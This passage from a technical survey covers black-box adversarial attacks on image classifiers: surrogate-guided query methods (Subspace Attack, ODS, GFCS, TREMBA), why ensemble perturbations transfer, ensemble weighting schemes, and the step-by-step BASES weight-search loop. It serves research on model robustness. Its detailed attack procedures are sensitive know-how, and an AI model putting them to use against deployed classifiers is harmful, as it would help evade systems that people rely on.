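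In *Subspace Attack*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) first tested whether searching a smaller space helps by itself. They ran Bandits against a CIFAR-10 classifier, restricting its search to combinations of m random directions. Beyond m = 500, neither the failure rate nor the number of queries changed much, and at m = 2,000 the attack failed about as often as in the full space of 3,072 dimensions. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem has fewer dimensions than the image has pixel values. The result also fits the earlier calculation that a random subspace saves no queries.

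They then replaced the random directions with the gradients of up to nine surrogates, recomputed at every step. The spaces spanned by these gradients contained more of the victim's gradient than random spaces with the same number of dimensions, and the attack failed less often.

The full method changes one part of Bandits. At each step, Bandits adds a random pattern to its running estimate for one query and subtracts it for the other. Subspace Attack also makes two queries per step, but it replaces the random pattern with the gradient of one surrogate, chosen at random each time. The attacker gets more than one direction from each surrogate by applying dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units before computing the gradient. The share of units switched off rises from 5% to 50% during the attack.

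On Inception v3, with an ℓ∞ budget of 5% of the colour range and a limit of 10,000 queries, Yan and colleagues needed a mean of 462 queries and a median of 96, compared with 887 and 222 for Bandits. Their failure rate was 1.1%, compared with 4.2% for Bandits. They trained their three surrogates on 75,000 images, none of which were in the victim's training set.

The savings were smaller in targeted attacks. Against the CIFAR-10 classifier, the mean number of queries fell by 13%, from 5,003 to 4,360, although the median fell by more than half. A surrogate apparently helps most on images that are already fairly easy to attack.

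Yan and colleagues also varied the surrogates' training data while keeping the same five network designs. Each cell below gives the mean number of queries for successful attacks, the failure rate, and the mean for all attacks with each failure counted as 10,000 queries. For Bandits, which uses no surrogates, these figures are 713, 1.2% and 824.

| Surrogates' training images | Without dropout | With dropout |
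|---|---|---|
| 2,000, separate from the victim's | 519; 9.6%; 1,429 | 392; 0.3%; 421 |
| 10,000, separate from the victim's | 239; 3.2%; 551 | 212; 0.3%; 241 |
| The victim's own 50,000 | 59; 1.4%; 198 | 111; 0.2%; 131 |

Without dropout, the attacker searches at most five directions at each step in all three rows, yet the mean query count over successful attacks varies by a factor of nine. That difference must come from how well the surrogates' gradients match the victim's, because the size of the search space can't explain it. When failed attacks are included, weak surrogates without dropout are worse than no surrogates. The attack gets stuck when none of the five directions helps, and dropout gives it other directions to try.

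The number of surrogates mattered much less than their training. With dropout and the smallest training set, the attack needed an average of 400 queries with one surrogate and 392 with five.

### Directions that change the victim's outputs

Dropout is one way of getting new directions when a surrogate's loss gradient fails. Another is to use the gradients of all its class scores. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, observe that random noise in the pixels barely moves a network's outputs, so an attacker who tests noise patterns keeps getting nearly the same answer. Their method, output diversified sampling (ODS), picks a random direction in the space of outputs and asks how the surrogate's pixels would have to change to move that way:

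v_ODS = ∇_x( wᵀf(x) ) / ‖∇_x( wᵀf(x) )‖₂

Here f(x) is the surrogate's vector of logits, and w holds one random number between −1 and 1 for each class. The result is a random mixture of the class gradients. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, so the attacker searches at most 1,000 dimensions per surrogate at any one image.

With VGG-19 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, ODS perturbations spread the victim's outputs about ten times as far apart as Gaussian noise did. Surrogates with random weights did not produce this spread. The advantage must come from what the surrogate learned in training, because an untrained network also has only 1,000 class gradients and so restricts the search to an equally small space.

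Tashiro and colleagues replaced the low-frequency waves in SimBA with ODS directions, using four surrogates to attack ResNet-50. Over 300 images, the mean number of queries fell from 909 to 242 in untargeted attacks and from 7,114 to 3,503 in targeted ones, with success rates of at least 97%.

They also built ODS-RGF, which estimates the gradient from ODS directions, and compared it with P-RGF using a single ResNet-34 surrogate. The difference was greatest in targeted attacks under an ℓ∞ budget, where plain random directions succeeded on 25.0% of the images, P-RGF on 65.3% and ODS-RGF on 92.0%. P-RGF biases all its directions towards one gradient, and the gradient for a particular wrong class may match poorly between networks. ODS mixes the gradients of all the classes, so it depends less on any one of them, which may explain why it does better here.

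A surrogate may not save any queries in easy attacks. In untargeted attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget, ODS-RGF needed an average of 78 queries with four surrogates, while the Square Attack needed 60 without any.

### Following the surrogate first

P-RGF and ODS both limit how much they rely on the surrogate, and *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* argues that they should rely on it more. Its method is GFCS, for "Gradient First, Coimage Second". The coimage is the space of directions that change the outputs of a linear approximation of the surrogate, and ODS samples from this space.

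The attacker tests each step as in SimBA, but along the gradient of the margin loss on one surrogate. If steps in both directions along that gradient fail, the attacker tries the other surrogates' gradients. The attacker turns to ODS directions only when every surrogate has failed at the current image, and tests them one at a time until one works. The attacker then goes back to the loss gradients.

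The paper compares several methods on the same 2,000 ImageNet images per victim. All the methods had one ResNet-152 surrogate, the same ℓ2 budget as the P-RGF experiments, and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the median query count for untargeted attacks.

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA with ODS, original step | 117 | 91.5 | 275 |
| SimBA with ODS, step ten times as long | 15 | 11 | 36 |
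| P-RGF, original settings | 128 | 62 | 282 |
| P-RGF, settings taken from ODS-RGF | 48 | 16 | 90 |
| ODS-RGF | 44 | 33 | 77 |
| GFCS | 6 | 4 | 18 |

Much of the difference between the older methods comes from their settings. A longer step makes SimBA with ODS about eight times as efficient. When P-RGF uses the same settings as ODS-RGF, it comes close to ODS-RGF on two victim models and needs half as many queries on the third. These comparisons cover only untargeted attacks, so the advantage of ODS-RGF in targeted attacks may be real.

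GFCS needs a median of four to six queries, with a single surrogate and no search over weights. That is close to what Cai and colleagues report for weight search, which a later section compares with these methods.

On most images, GFCS relies almost entirely on the loss gradients. Many attacks on Inception v3 succeeded within about ten queries with little or no use of ODS. When GFCS did need ODS, the ODS steps typically took about ten times as many queries as the gradient steps.

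Removing the ODS fallback shows how often the surrogates' loss gradients are enough on their own. The four surrogates in the second column are VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2.

| Success rate with loss gradients only | One surrogate | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.6% | 98.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 96.5% |
| Inception v3 | 38.3% | 80.2% |

With one surrogate, the attacker can only move back or forth along one line at each step, and the attack often gets stuck. Adding three more surrogates prevents most of these failures. Some of the improvement may be because the larger set includes a close relative of VGG-16. But the success rate on Inception v3 also more than doubles, even though neither set includes a close relative of it. With the fallback restored, the median number of queries on Inception v3 falls from 18 with one surrogate to 9 with all four.

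### Starting from a transferred perturbation

An attacker can also use surrogates only at the start of an attack. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) first build a perturbation on local models and submit it to the victim. If it fails, they use it as the starting point for an ordinary image-space search. They also tune the local models with the labels the victim returns, an approach a later section covers.

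Suya, Chi and colleagues report that an attacker who has a batch of images and attacks the most promising ones first can reliably find adversarial examples with only a handful of queries. This is easier than fooling the victim on every image in a test set, since an attacker who needs only a few successes, on any of the images, can skip the hard ones.

The savings from a starting point vary widely. In the experiment by Suya, Suri and colleagues described earlier, it cut the Square Attack's mean number of queries by 95%. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, found much smaller savings from giving NES a starting point built with PGD on four surrogates. In targeted attacks on ImageNet networks, this saved 44% of the queries on VGG-19 but only 9% on MobileNetV2. A cruder starting point, built with a single gradient step, slightly increased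 the number of queries on two of the four victims.

Both results can be right. A starting point saves nearly all the queries on images where it succeeds immediately, so the mean depends heavily on how many such images there are. On the other images, the attacker still has to search the full pixel space, where NES is slow.

### Searching a generator's code

Huang and Zhang's own method, TREMBA, keeps using what the surrogates provided throughout the search. Before the attack, they train a network called a generator, which has two parts. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers z, and the decoder D turns z into a perturbation:

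δ = ε · tanh(D(z))

The tanh function keeps every entry between −1 and 1, so the perturbation stays within the ℓ∞ budget. Training adjusts the generator, without querying the victim, until its perturbations fool the surrogates by a wide margin.

During the attack, the encoder computes a starting value of z from the image, and NES then adjusts z based on the victim's outputs. For a 224 × 224 image, Huang and Zhang's encoder produces 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 numbers, about 1% of the number of pixel values.

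Huang and Zhang trained the generator on 49,000 ImageNet images, with VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet as surrogates, and tested it on 1,000 others. The table covers targeted attacks meant to make each victim model classify images as a tench, a kind of fish. The ℓ∞ budget was about 3% of the colour range, and the limit was 50,000 queries. To compare methods fairly, they count each failure beyond the most successful method's total as 50,000 queries.

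| Mean queries, targeted | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 12,283 | 14,418 | 12,538 | 10,276 |
| NES from a transferred start | 6,854 | 8,737 | 8,627 | 9,375 |
| P-RGF from a transferred start | 2,262 | 6,309 | 7,263 | 10,048 |
| TREMBA | 853 | 1,206 | 1,124 | 1,210 |

TREMBA needs 88% to 93% fewer queries than NES and performs about equally well on all four victims. P-RGF gains a lot on VGG-19, a close relative of one of the surrogates, but almost nothing on MobileNetV2. Huang and Zhang attribute the difference to the kind of perturbation. PGD on a surrogate produces noise-like perturbations, while their generator produces recognisable patterns, such as fish scales, that are likely to push different networks toward the same class.

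The drawback is a long training run for every target class, because a generator trained to produce tench perturbations can't produce any others. GFCS can use the same surrogates for any target class without further training.

Huang and Zhang also tested whether the small number of variables explains their result. AutoZOOM, an earlier attack, searches the code of a network trained only to compress and reconstruct images, and uses no surrogate classifier. It performed worse than NES on all four victims, even though it searched a smaller space. Cutting its code to 512 numbers lowered its success rate in untargeted attacks on VGG-19 from 94.2% to 64.4% and raised its mean query count from 5,184 to 19,684. Huang and Zhang also shrank the space that P-RGF searches, which raised its mean query count on three victims and lowered it on one.

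A small search space is therefore not enough. The experiment doesn't show how much the small space contributes to TREMBA's performance, because Huang and Zhang shrank the search spaces of the competing methods but kept TREMBA's latent code at one size. Separating this contribution from that of the surrogates would require training generators with latent codes of different lengths on the same surrogates.

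### When the victim returns only labels

A hard-label victim returns only a label, so an attacker can't measure slopes to weigh one direction against another, as P-RGF does. Surrogates can still suggest directions to try. The Boundary Attack, an earlier hard-label method, starts from an image the victim already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only steps that preserve the wrong label. Tashiro and colleagues replaced the random steps with ODS directions from four surrogates.

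The metric is the median ℓ2 length of the perturbation that remained after a fixed number of queries. On this scale, the ℓ2 budget in the P-RGF and GFCS experiments is 12.3. HopSkipJump is another hard-label attack that uses no surrogates.

| Median ℓ2 length | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 1,000 queries | Targeted, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 45.07 | 4.30 | 73.94 | 27.05 |
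| HopSkipJump | 14.86 | 1.79 | 65.88 | 18.25 |
| Boundary Attack with ODS | 7.57 | 0.57 | 27.24 | 3.76 |

With surrogates, the median untargeted perturbation is within that budget after 1,000 queries. In targeted attacks, it drops below the budget between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, while HopSkipJump's median is still above it after 10,000. Hard-label attacks with surrogates thus still need far more queries than score-based ones, which succeed on many images within ten queries.

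Tashiro and colleagues repeated the test with five much weaker surrogates, small networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes that included none of the attacked images' classes. After 10,000 queries, the median was 0.98 in untargeted attacks and 8.39 in targeted ones. Both figures are roughly twice those for the original surrogates but less than a third of those for the plain Boundary Attack. These surrogates have no output for the correct class, so they can't provide the gradient of the victim's loss that P-RGF and GFCS rely on. ODS can still use them because it needs only features that the surrogate and victim share, and networks trained on different objects evidently share many.

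## Why do perturbations built on several models fool a model the attacker has never seen?

Some surrogate-guided attacks fool the victim with their first query. They rely on transfer, which occurs when a perturbation built on some models also fools another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that transfer between large image classifiers is common in untargeted attacks but very rare in targeted ones. Targeted transfer became much more frequent when they built each perturbation on several models at once.

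### From one surrogate to four

Liu and colleagues used five ImageNet networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They chose 100 images that all five classified correctly and gave each a target label far in meaning from the true one. They first built perturbations on each network alone and tested them on the other four. They then treated each network in turn as the victim and built perturbations on the remaining four, weighting them equally.

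The table gives the share of images for which the attack succeeded against a network not used to build the perturbation. Perturbation size is the root-mean-square change in colour levels.

| | One surrogate | Four surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted success | 61–95%, average 80% | 94–100%, average 97% |
| Size of untargeted perturbations | about 23 | about 17 |
| Targeted success | 0–4%, average 1.6% | 11–46%, average 32% |
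| Size of targeted perturbations | about 23 | about 30 |

In the untargeted attacks, the ensemble's perturbations were smaller and still transferred better. In the targeted attacks they were larger, but their size doesn't seem to explain the improvement. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the targeted perturbations built on one network, these transferred no better than before.

The ensemble worked best on victims that resembled its members. When the victim was a ResNet, the ensemble contained the other two ResNets, and the targeted success rate was 38% to 46%. The rate was 24% on VGG-16 and 11% on GoogLeNet, neither of which closely resembled any of the surrogates. With 100 images, each rate is uncertain by several percentage points, but the gap between the ResNets and GoogLeNet is too large to be due to chance.

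Liu and colleagues also tested their perturbations on Clarifai, a commercial classifier whose design, training data and labels they did not know. They judged that 18% of the targeted perturbations built on four networks produced a label close to the intended one, compared with 2% of those built on VGG-16 alone.

### Three ways to combine surrogates

An ensemble attack has to combine the outputs of N surrogates into one loss. Attackers can average the surrogates' probabilities, their logits or their losses (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*). The table shows a targeted attack with the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the target class's probability. Surrogate i has logits z_i, target-class probability p_i and ensemble weight w_i. The last column shows how fast the loss falls as surrogate i's target logit rises, which measures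 how much the attack focuses on that surrogate.

| What the attacker averages | Loss | Push on surrogate i |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | −log Σ_i w_i p_i | w_i p_i (1 − p_i) / Σ_j w_j p_j |
| Logits | −log p̄, where p̄ is the target's softmax probability for the logits Σ_i w_i z_i | w_i (1 − p̄) |
| Losses | −Σ_i w_i log p_i | w_i (1 − p_i) |

Suppose two surrogates have equal weights, and the target class has probability 0.9 on one and 0.001 on the other. Averaging probabilities makes the attack push 90 times as hard on the surrogate it has already fooled as on the other. Averaging logits makes it push equally on both, and averaging losses makes it push ten times as hard on the one it has not yet fooled.

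Liu and colleagues wrote their objective as an average of the surrogates' probabilities, which assumes that all the surrogates have the same classes and that a probability of 0.9 means about the same on each. The average can also be high even if some surrogates give the target class a low probability. In their experiments, between 1% and 37% of the targeted perturbations failed on a given network used to build them.

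Averaging logits also requires a common list of classes, and it assumes that the logits have similar scales. If one network's logits are typically twice as large as another's, that network has about twice as much influence on the average when the weights are equal. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which averaging logits was the most effective of the three methods.

Averaging losses only requires a number from each surrogate that the attacker can lower by following its gradient with respect to the image, so the surrogates can have different classes, or none. An image encoder, for example, turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two encoders may produce embeddings of different lengths, which can't be meaningfully averaged. But the attacker can still measure the distance between the perturbed image's embedding and a chosen target image's embedding in each encoder,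 and add up these distances.

*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Chuan Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines encoders in this way. (Yanpei Liu led the 2016 experiments.) *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also uses a weighted sum of encoder losses, and recomputes the weights from the encoders' similarity scores. The losses still need comparable scales, or the one with the steepest gradient dominates the sum.

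### Nearly perpendicular gradients and neighbouring boundaries

One explanation of transfer is that networks trained for the same task learn similar functions, so changing an image in a direction that misleads one network tends to mislead the others. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, connects this explanation to the idea that networks behave almost linearly around an image, so a perturbation's effect depends mainly on its direction.

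On ImageNet, the evidence for shared gradient directions is weaker than this suggests. Yanpei Liu and colleagues compared the gradients of their five networks and found that the cosine between any two was close to zero for most images, so most of each network's gradient is not shared with the others. The networks could still share a useful direction, because a surrogate gradient with a cosine of only 0.1 with the target's gradient is as useful as many random directions, as the earlier calculation showed.

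The networks' decision boundaries, where the predicted label changes, agree much better. Yanpei Liu and colleagues took a photograph of an anemone fish and mapped the labels each network gives on a plane through that image. One axis was VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random direction perpendicular to it. All five networks stopped recognising the fish at similar distances from the original image. Along VGG-16's gradient, the three ResNets also made the same first mistake, labelling the fish an orange.

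The map also suggests why targeted perturbations rarely transfer. Each network assigned at most 21 of the 1,000 labels across the whole plane. An untargeted attack only has to cross a boundary that the networks roughly share, while a targeted one has to reach the region of one particular class. The networks disagreed about how to classify points far from the original image.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how close different models' boundaries are. They used MNIST, a set of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. In the direction that fools one neural network, that network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the ℓ2 norm and 0.32 from a second network's boundary, which could be nearer to the image or farther away. A perturbation that goes slightly past the first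 boundary will therefore often fool the second network too, which is why a positive κ in the margin loss can help transfer.

### Overfitting to one network

A perturbation can also exploit a quirk of the network it was built on. In the plane through the anemone fish, VGG-16 had a small hole in the region where it recognised the fish that the other networks lacked. A perturbation that lands in this hole fools only VGG-16. Yanpei Liu and colleagues could fool each network with a root-mean-square change of less than 2 levels, but these small perturbations transferred poorly.

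Fitting a perturbation to surrogates resembles fitting a model to training examples, with the victim as the test example. A perturbation fitted to only one surrogate may not generalise. In the targeted experiments, perturbations built on one network succeeded on that network every time and on the others 1.6% of the time. Those built on four networks succeeded on the surrogates 81% of the time and on the victim 32% of the time. This combination of lower success on the surrogates and higher success on the victim is consistent with less overfitting.

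The overfitting explanation is compatible with the one based on shared directions. When the attacker adds the surrogates' gradients, the parts they have in common add up, while the parts specific to each model tend to cancel. An ensemble can reduce overfitting to the surrogates only if the victim shares some of what remains.

### Adversarial subspaces that overlap

Tramèr and colleagues asked how many different directions fool a network at a given image, and how many of these also fool another network. Suppose the loss is roughly linear with gradient g, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of ε, and the loss must rise by γ to change the label. A direction works if its cosine with g is at least

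a = γ / (ε‖g‖)

The squared cosines between g and a set of mutually perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so at most 1/a² of these directions can work. Tramèr and colleagues prove, by constructing such a set, that this limit, rounded down, can be reached as long as it doesn't exceed the number of pixels. They call the space the set spans the adversarial subspace.

The shortest perturbation that works has length γ/‖g‖. The dimension of the subspace is the square of the ratio of the attacker's budget to this length, so it depends on the budget as well as on the network. An attacker whose budget is five times the shortest length has 25 perpendicular directions to choose from.

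They tried the method on two pairs of MNIST networks, with a budget of ε = 5:

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that fool the source network | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Of these, directions that also fool the other network | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random points in the subspace that fool the source network | 99% | 80% |
| Random points in the subspace that fool the other network | 89% | 63% |

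The two fully connected networks share a large region of harmful perturbations. The convolutional networks share only about two of the 15 directions, yet most random points in the subspace fool both. This is probably because each direction is constructed to have a cosine of only about 0.26 with the gradient, just enough to fool the source model, whereas a mixture of several can point closer to the gradient and go well past the decision boundary.

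These dimensions don't apply to ImageNet. A budget of 5 on MNIST allows a root-mean-square change of 18% of the pixel range, compared with about 3% in many ImageNet experiments. Tramèr and colleagues also tested only pairs of networks, not ensembles. *PubDef* (2023) later took 264 adversarial versions of the same CIFAR-10 image, built on different source models, and looked for a few directions that account for most of the variation among them. It found some evidence of such a low-dimensional space, but only for perturbations built on networks trained to resist attack.

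If the subspaces do overlap, a perturbation that fools four surrogates lies where their adversarial regions intersect, and is more likely to fall inside the victim's adversarial region than a perturbation chosen to fool one surrogate.

Some of this overlap comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues computed the average 3 and the average 7 in MNIST and moved each digit an ℓ2 distance of 4 towards the other class, without using any network. This cut the accuracy of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43% and that of a convolutional network from 99.9% to 76%.

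They also built a case where transfer fails. They altered two central pixels so that the product of their values was negative in every image of a 3 and positive in every image of a 7. A linear model can't use this pattern, but a model with quadratic terms can rely on it entirely. Small perturbations still fooled each model, but those built on one didn't fool the other. An attacker could fool both by adding the two perturbations together, but would have to know about both features first. Adding surrogates therefore helps only if at least some of them rely on the same features as the victim.

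### More surrogates, and more different ones

How much an extra surrogate adds depends on how closely it resembles the others, which the earlier calculation for perpendicular gradients left out. Suppose there are k surrogates with gradients of equal length, any two of these gradients have a cosine of c, and each has a cosine of α with the victim's gradient. The sum of the surrogates' gradients then has a cosine with the victim's gradient of

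α√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

| Surrogates | α = 0.1, c = 0.1 | α = 0.1, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| No limit | 0.32 | 0.18 |

In the middle column, the surrogates resemble one another no more than they resemble the victim, and adding more continues to help well beyond the first few. Additional surrogates help little after the first few in the last column, where they resemble one another more than the victim. Variety is useful as long as it lowers c without also lowering α. A surrogate that differs from the others because it is badly trained would lower both.

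Chuan Liu and colleagues measured the effect of size directly. They collected 64 ImageNet classifiers of many designs, drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and attacked seven other networks. The attacks were targeted, with 100 images, five target classes and an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels. The success rate followed

success rate = a · log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore added about the same number of percentage points. The constants a and C depend on the victim and the target class. The fitted lines missed the measured success rates by about five or six points on average, and small ensembles varied a lot depending on which surrogates they happened to contain.

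This pattern must end once the success rate reaches 100%. In untargeted attacks, Chuan Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2 levels to see the pattern, because with larger budgets the attacks soon succeeded on every image. Their random ensembles also became more varied as they grew, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of surrogates from the effect of their variety.

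Chuan Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem to motivate the pattern. If the surrogates are independent random draws from the same population as the victims, the average loss across that population comes within about D/2T of the best possible value as T grows, where D is the number of pixel values and T is the number of surrogates. For a 224 × 224 colour image and 64 surrogates, D/2T is 1,176, while the losses they measured were mostly below 10, so the theorem is no guide to ensembles of this size. They treat it only as a sign of convergence, since networks trained on the same ImageNet images are not independent draws.

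Large ensembles also make it harder to find a step that works against every surrogate. If 64 gradients are perpendicular and equally long, their average has a cosine of only 0.125 with each of them, compared with 0.5 for an ensemble of four, so a step along the average does little to fool any single surrogate. Chuan Liu and colleagues saw the averaged gradient shrink towards zero as they added surrogates to an attack that takes ordinary sign steps with momentum, meaning that each step keeps part of the previous direction. The success rate still rose with ensemble size, but more slowly. The logarithmic pattern appeared only with methods that reduce the conflict between surrogates' gradients, for instance by steering towards perturbations at which the gradients agree.

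Attackers can also get more surrogates without finding more networks, by using checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different stages of its training. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) compares its own attack with a checkpoint-based one that uses 28 surrogates in total, taken from six networks in one test and from eight in another. Checkpoints of one network share its design, its data and much of its training, so their gradients are probably more alike than those of separate networks. By the formula above, 28 checkpoints from six networks should therefore help less than 28 separately trained networks.

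### Choosing the weights without asking the victim

The experiments so far gave all surrogates equal weights, which can underuse good surrogates. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares equal weights with its own method, HEAT, on several ensembles. The table shows untargeted success rates on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8 levels, averaged over three convolutional and three transformer victims.

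| Surrogates | Equal weights: convolutional; transformer | HEAT: convolutional; transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Inception v3 | 11%; 3% | 20%; 5% |
| ViT-Tiny, DeiT-Tiny (transformers) | 33%; 44% | 34%; 58% |
| All four | 17%; 10% | 36%; 47% |

When the surrogates were weighted equally, adding the two convolutional networks to the two transformers roughly halved the success rate on convolutional victims and cut it by more than three-quarters on transformer victims. This is probably because equal weights don't give the surrogates equal influence. If the convolutional networks have steeper gradients, they dominate the sum, and the more useful transformers contribute little. HEAT avoids most of this loss, but it still does better on transformer victims without the convolutional networks.

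HEAT first looks for a direction that the surrogates share. It stacks their gradients into a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the gradients they account for. HEAT adds up the top-ranked directions, giving the higher-ranked ones more weight. It then gives a surrogate more weight if a perturbation built on it alone also raises the other surrogates' losses. The surrogate's weight also depends on its loss at the shared perturbation and on how similar its gradient is to the other surrogates' gradients. In the paper's text, similar surrogates get a larger factor, but in its formula they get a smaller one.

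On ImageNet, HEAT succeeded on 44.1% of images on average, compared with 18.4% for equal weights and 38.3% for AdaEA, an earlier method that also adapts the weights. On CIFAR-100, it beat AdaEA by less than one percentage point. Ma and colleagues added HEAT's parts one at a time on CIFAR-10. The shared direction alone raised the success rate from 13.0% to 31.7%, and adding the weights raised it to 40.3%, about a third of the total gain.

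Tang and colleagues' method, SMER, takes nearly the opposite approach. They argue that forcing the surrogates to agree throws away useful differences. SMER therefore attacks one surrogate at a time, in random order, and returns to a surrogate only after attacking all the others. After each step, it adjusts how much weight each surrogate gets, using a simple form of reinforcement learning with the combined surrogates' loss as the reward. This gives more weight to surrogates that the perturbation already fools.

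The table gives untargeted success rates on ImageNet networks, averaged over five convolutional victims and six transformers. All methods used the same two convolutional and two transformer surrogates, a budget of 16 levels and sign steps with momentum. SVRE, an earlier method, reduces the differences between the surrogates' gradients.

| | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims |
|---|---|---|
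| Equal weights | 81.8% | 78.5% |
| SVRE | 85.4% | 74.8% |
| AdaEA | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| SMER | 90.8% | 88.4% |

The weights probably contribute only part of SMER's gain. During a step on one surrogate, the weight multiplies that surrogate's logits, and SMER then rescales the gradient to a fixed length. A larger weight therefore changes how much each competing class counts in the gradient, but not the size of the step. Tang and colleagues did find that reweighting improved an ordinary ensemble attack and that switching to one surrogate at a time improved it further.

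SMER also takes more computation than the equal-weight attack. With four surrogates, it takes 16 inner steps in each of ten rounds, so it computes 160 gradients instead of 40. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, finds that combining surrogates improves transfer, but that many recent attacks owe their strong results to extra computation, which it recommends reporting. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reduces computation with a selective ensemble attack, which uses only some of the available surrogates at each iteration. For example, if an attacker used four of 20 surrogates at a time, each iteration would take a fifth of the computation that all 20 require.

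All these methods set the weights using only the surrogates, and the best ensemble depends on the victim. Tang and colleagues also ran SMER with three different sets of four surrogates, again with momentum, on three convolutional victims and three transformers:

| Surrogates | Convolutional victims | Transformer victims |
|---|---|---|
| Four convolutional networks | 91.4% | 51.6% |
| Four transformers | 80.0% | 98.3% |
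| Two of each | 85.8% | 83.4% |

The mixed ensemble is a reasonable choice for an attacker who doesn't know what kind of network the victim is, but for each kind, a more specialised ensemble does better. An attacker who has all these surrogates could give more weight to the ones that suit the victim, but has to query the victim to find out which those are.

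## How does a search over ensemble weights work?

Cai and colleagues call their weight-search method BASES, an acronym of their paper's title. The attacker starts with an ordinary ensemble attack that weights all surrogates equally. If it fails, the attacker slightly raises or lowers one surrogate's weight, builds a new perturbation on the reweighted ensemble, and checks whether the victim's loss has fallen.

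### One optimisation inside another

BASES consists of two nested problems. The inner problem takes the weights w = (w_1, …, w_N) as given and looks for the image within the perturbation budget that does best against the whole ensemble:

x*(w) = argmin_x′ Σ_i w_i L(f_i(x′), y*), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here argmin means the x′ that makes the sum smallest. The outer problem looks for the weights whose image does best against the victim f_v, with loss L_v:

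w* = argmin_w L_v( f_v(x*(w)), y* )

The attacker solves the inner problem with PGD, which requires no queries. Cai and colleagues call this stage the perturbation machine because it turns weights into a perturbed image. They sum the surrogates' losses because they found this worked better than combining probabilities or logits. Ten PGD steps don't reach the exact minimum, so in practice x*(w) is the image they produce.

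The outer problem needs queries because it contains the victim. If x*(w) changed smoothly with the weights, the chain rule would give the slope of the victim's loss with respect to the n-th weight:

∂L_v/∂w_n = ⟨ ∇_x L_v , ∂x*/∂w_n ⟩

The first factor is the victim's gradient, which has 150,528 unknown entries. The second is the rate at which the perturbed image changes as surrogate n gains weight, and it depends only on models the attacker has. The attacker can estimate the inner product of the two with two queries, one with w_n slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered, without estimating each entry of the gradient. Chen and colleagues used the same kind of difference for single pixel values.

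*RobustBlack* (2024) groups BASES with TREMBA as attacks that combine surrogates with query feedback. Both search over a short list of numbers that a fixed procedure turns into a perturbation. That procedure is PGD in BASES and a trained decoder in TREMBA. BASES therefore needs no training and works for any class the surrogates can predict, but each query takes much more computation than in TREMBA.

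Other nested attacks don't use the victim model in their optimization. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, make the starting perturbation the outer variable. They judge each starting point by how well the resulting perturbation works on a model the attacker also holds. This lets them compute an approximate derivative for the outer problem without queries, but the attack can't adapt to a particular victim.

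### The loop

In the targeted version, BASES proceeds as follows:

1. Set every weight to 1/N, run PGD and send the image to the victim. Stop if the victim outputs the target label.
2. Pick one surrogate n, in cyclic or random order.
3. Make two copies of the weights, one with w_n raised by η and one with w_n lowered by η. Rescale each copy so that its entries are non-negative and sum to 1.
4. Run PGD with each copy and query the victim with both images. Stop if either one succeeds.
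5. Keep the copy that gave the lower victim loss, together with its perturbation, and return to step 2.

Cai and colleagues use η = 0.005 and N = 20 surrogates from different network families, including VGG, ResNet, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet. All the weights start at 0.05, so η is a tenth of each starting weight. Raising one weight to 0.055 and rescaling leaves it at 0.0547 and each of the other 19 at 0.0498.

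These changes are small, and the query limit allows few of them. One pass through all 20 surrogates takes 41 queries, including the first, and a limit of 50 allows 24 rounds. If the attacker goes through the surrogates in cyclic order, no weight can end up more than about a third above or below its starting value, so the search never comes close to relying on a single surrogate or dropping one. Most attacks end well before the limit. An attack that takes three queries has made only one round of changes, and one that takes a single query has made none.

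Step 5 compares only the two new copies with each other. If both are worse than the previous weights, the attack still moves to the better of the two, so the victim's loss can rise from one round to the next. SimBA, by contrast, makes no change when neither direction helps.

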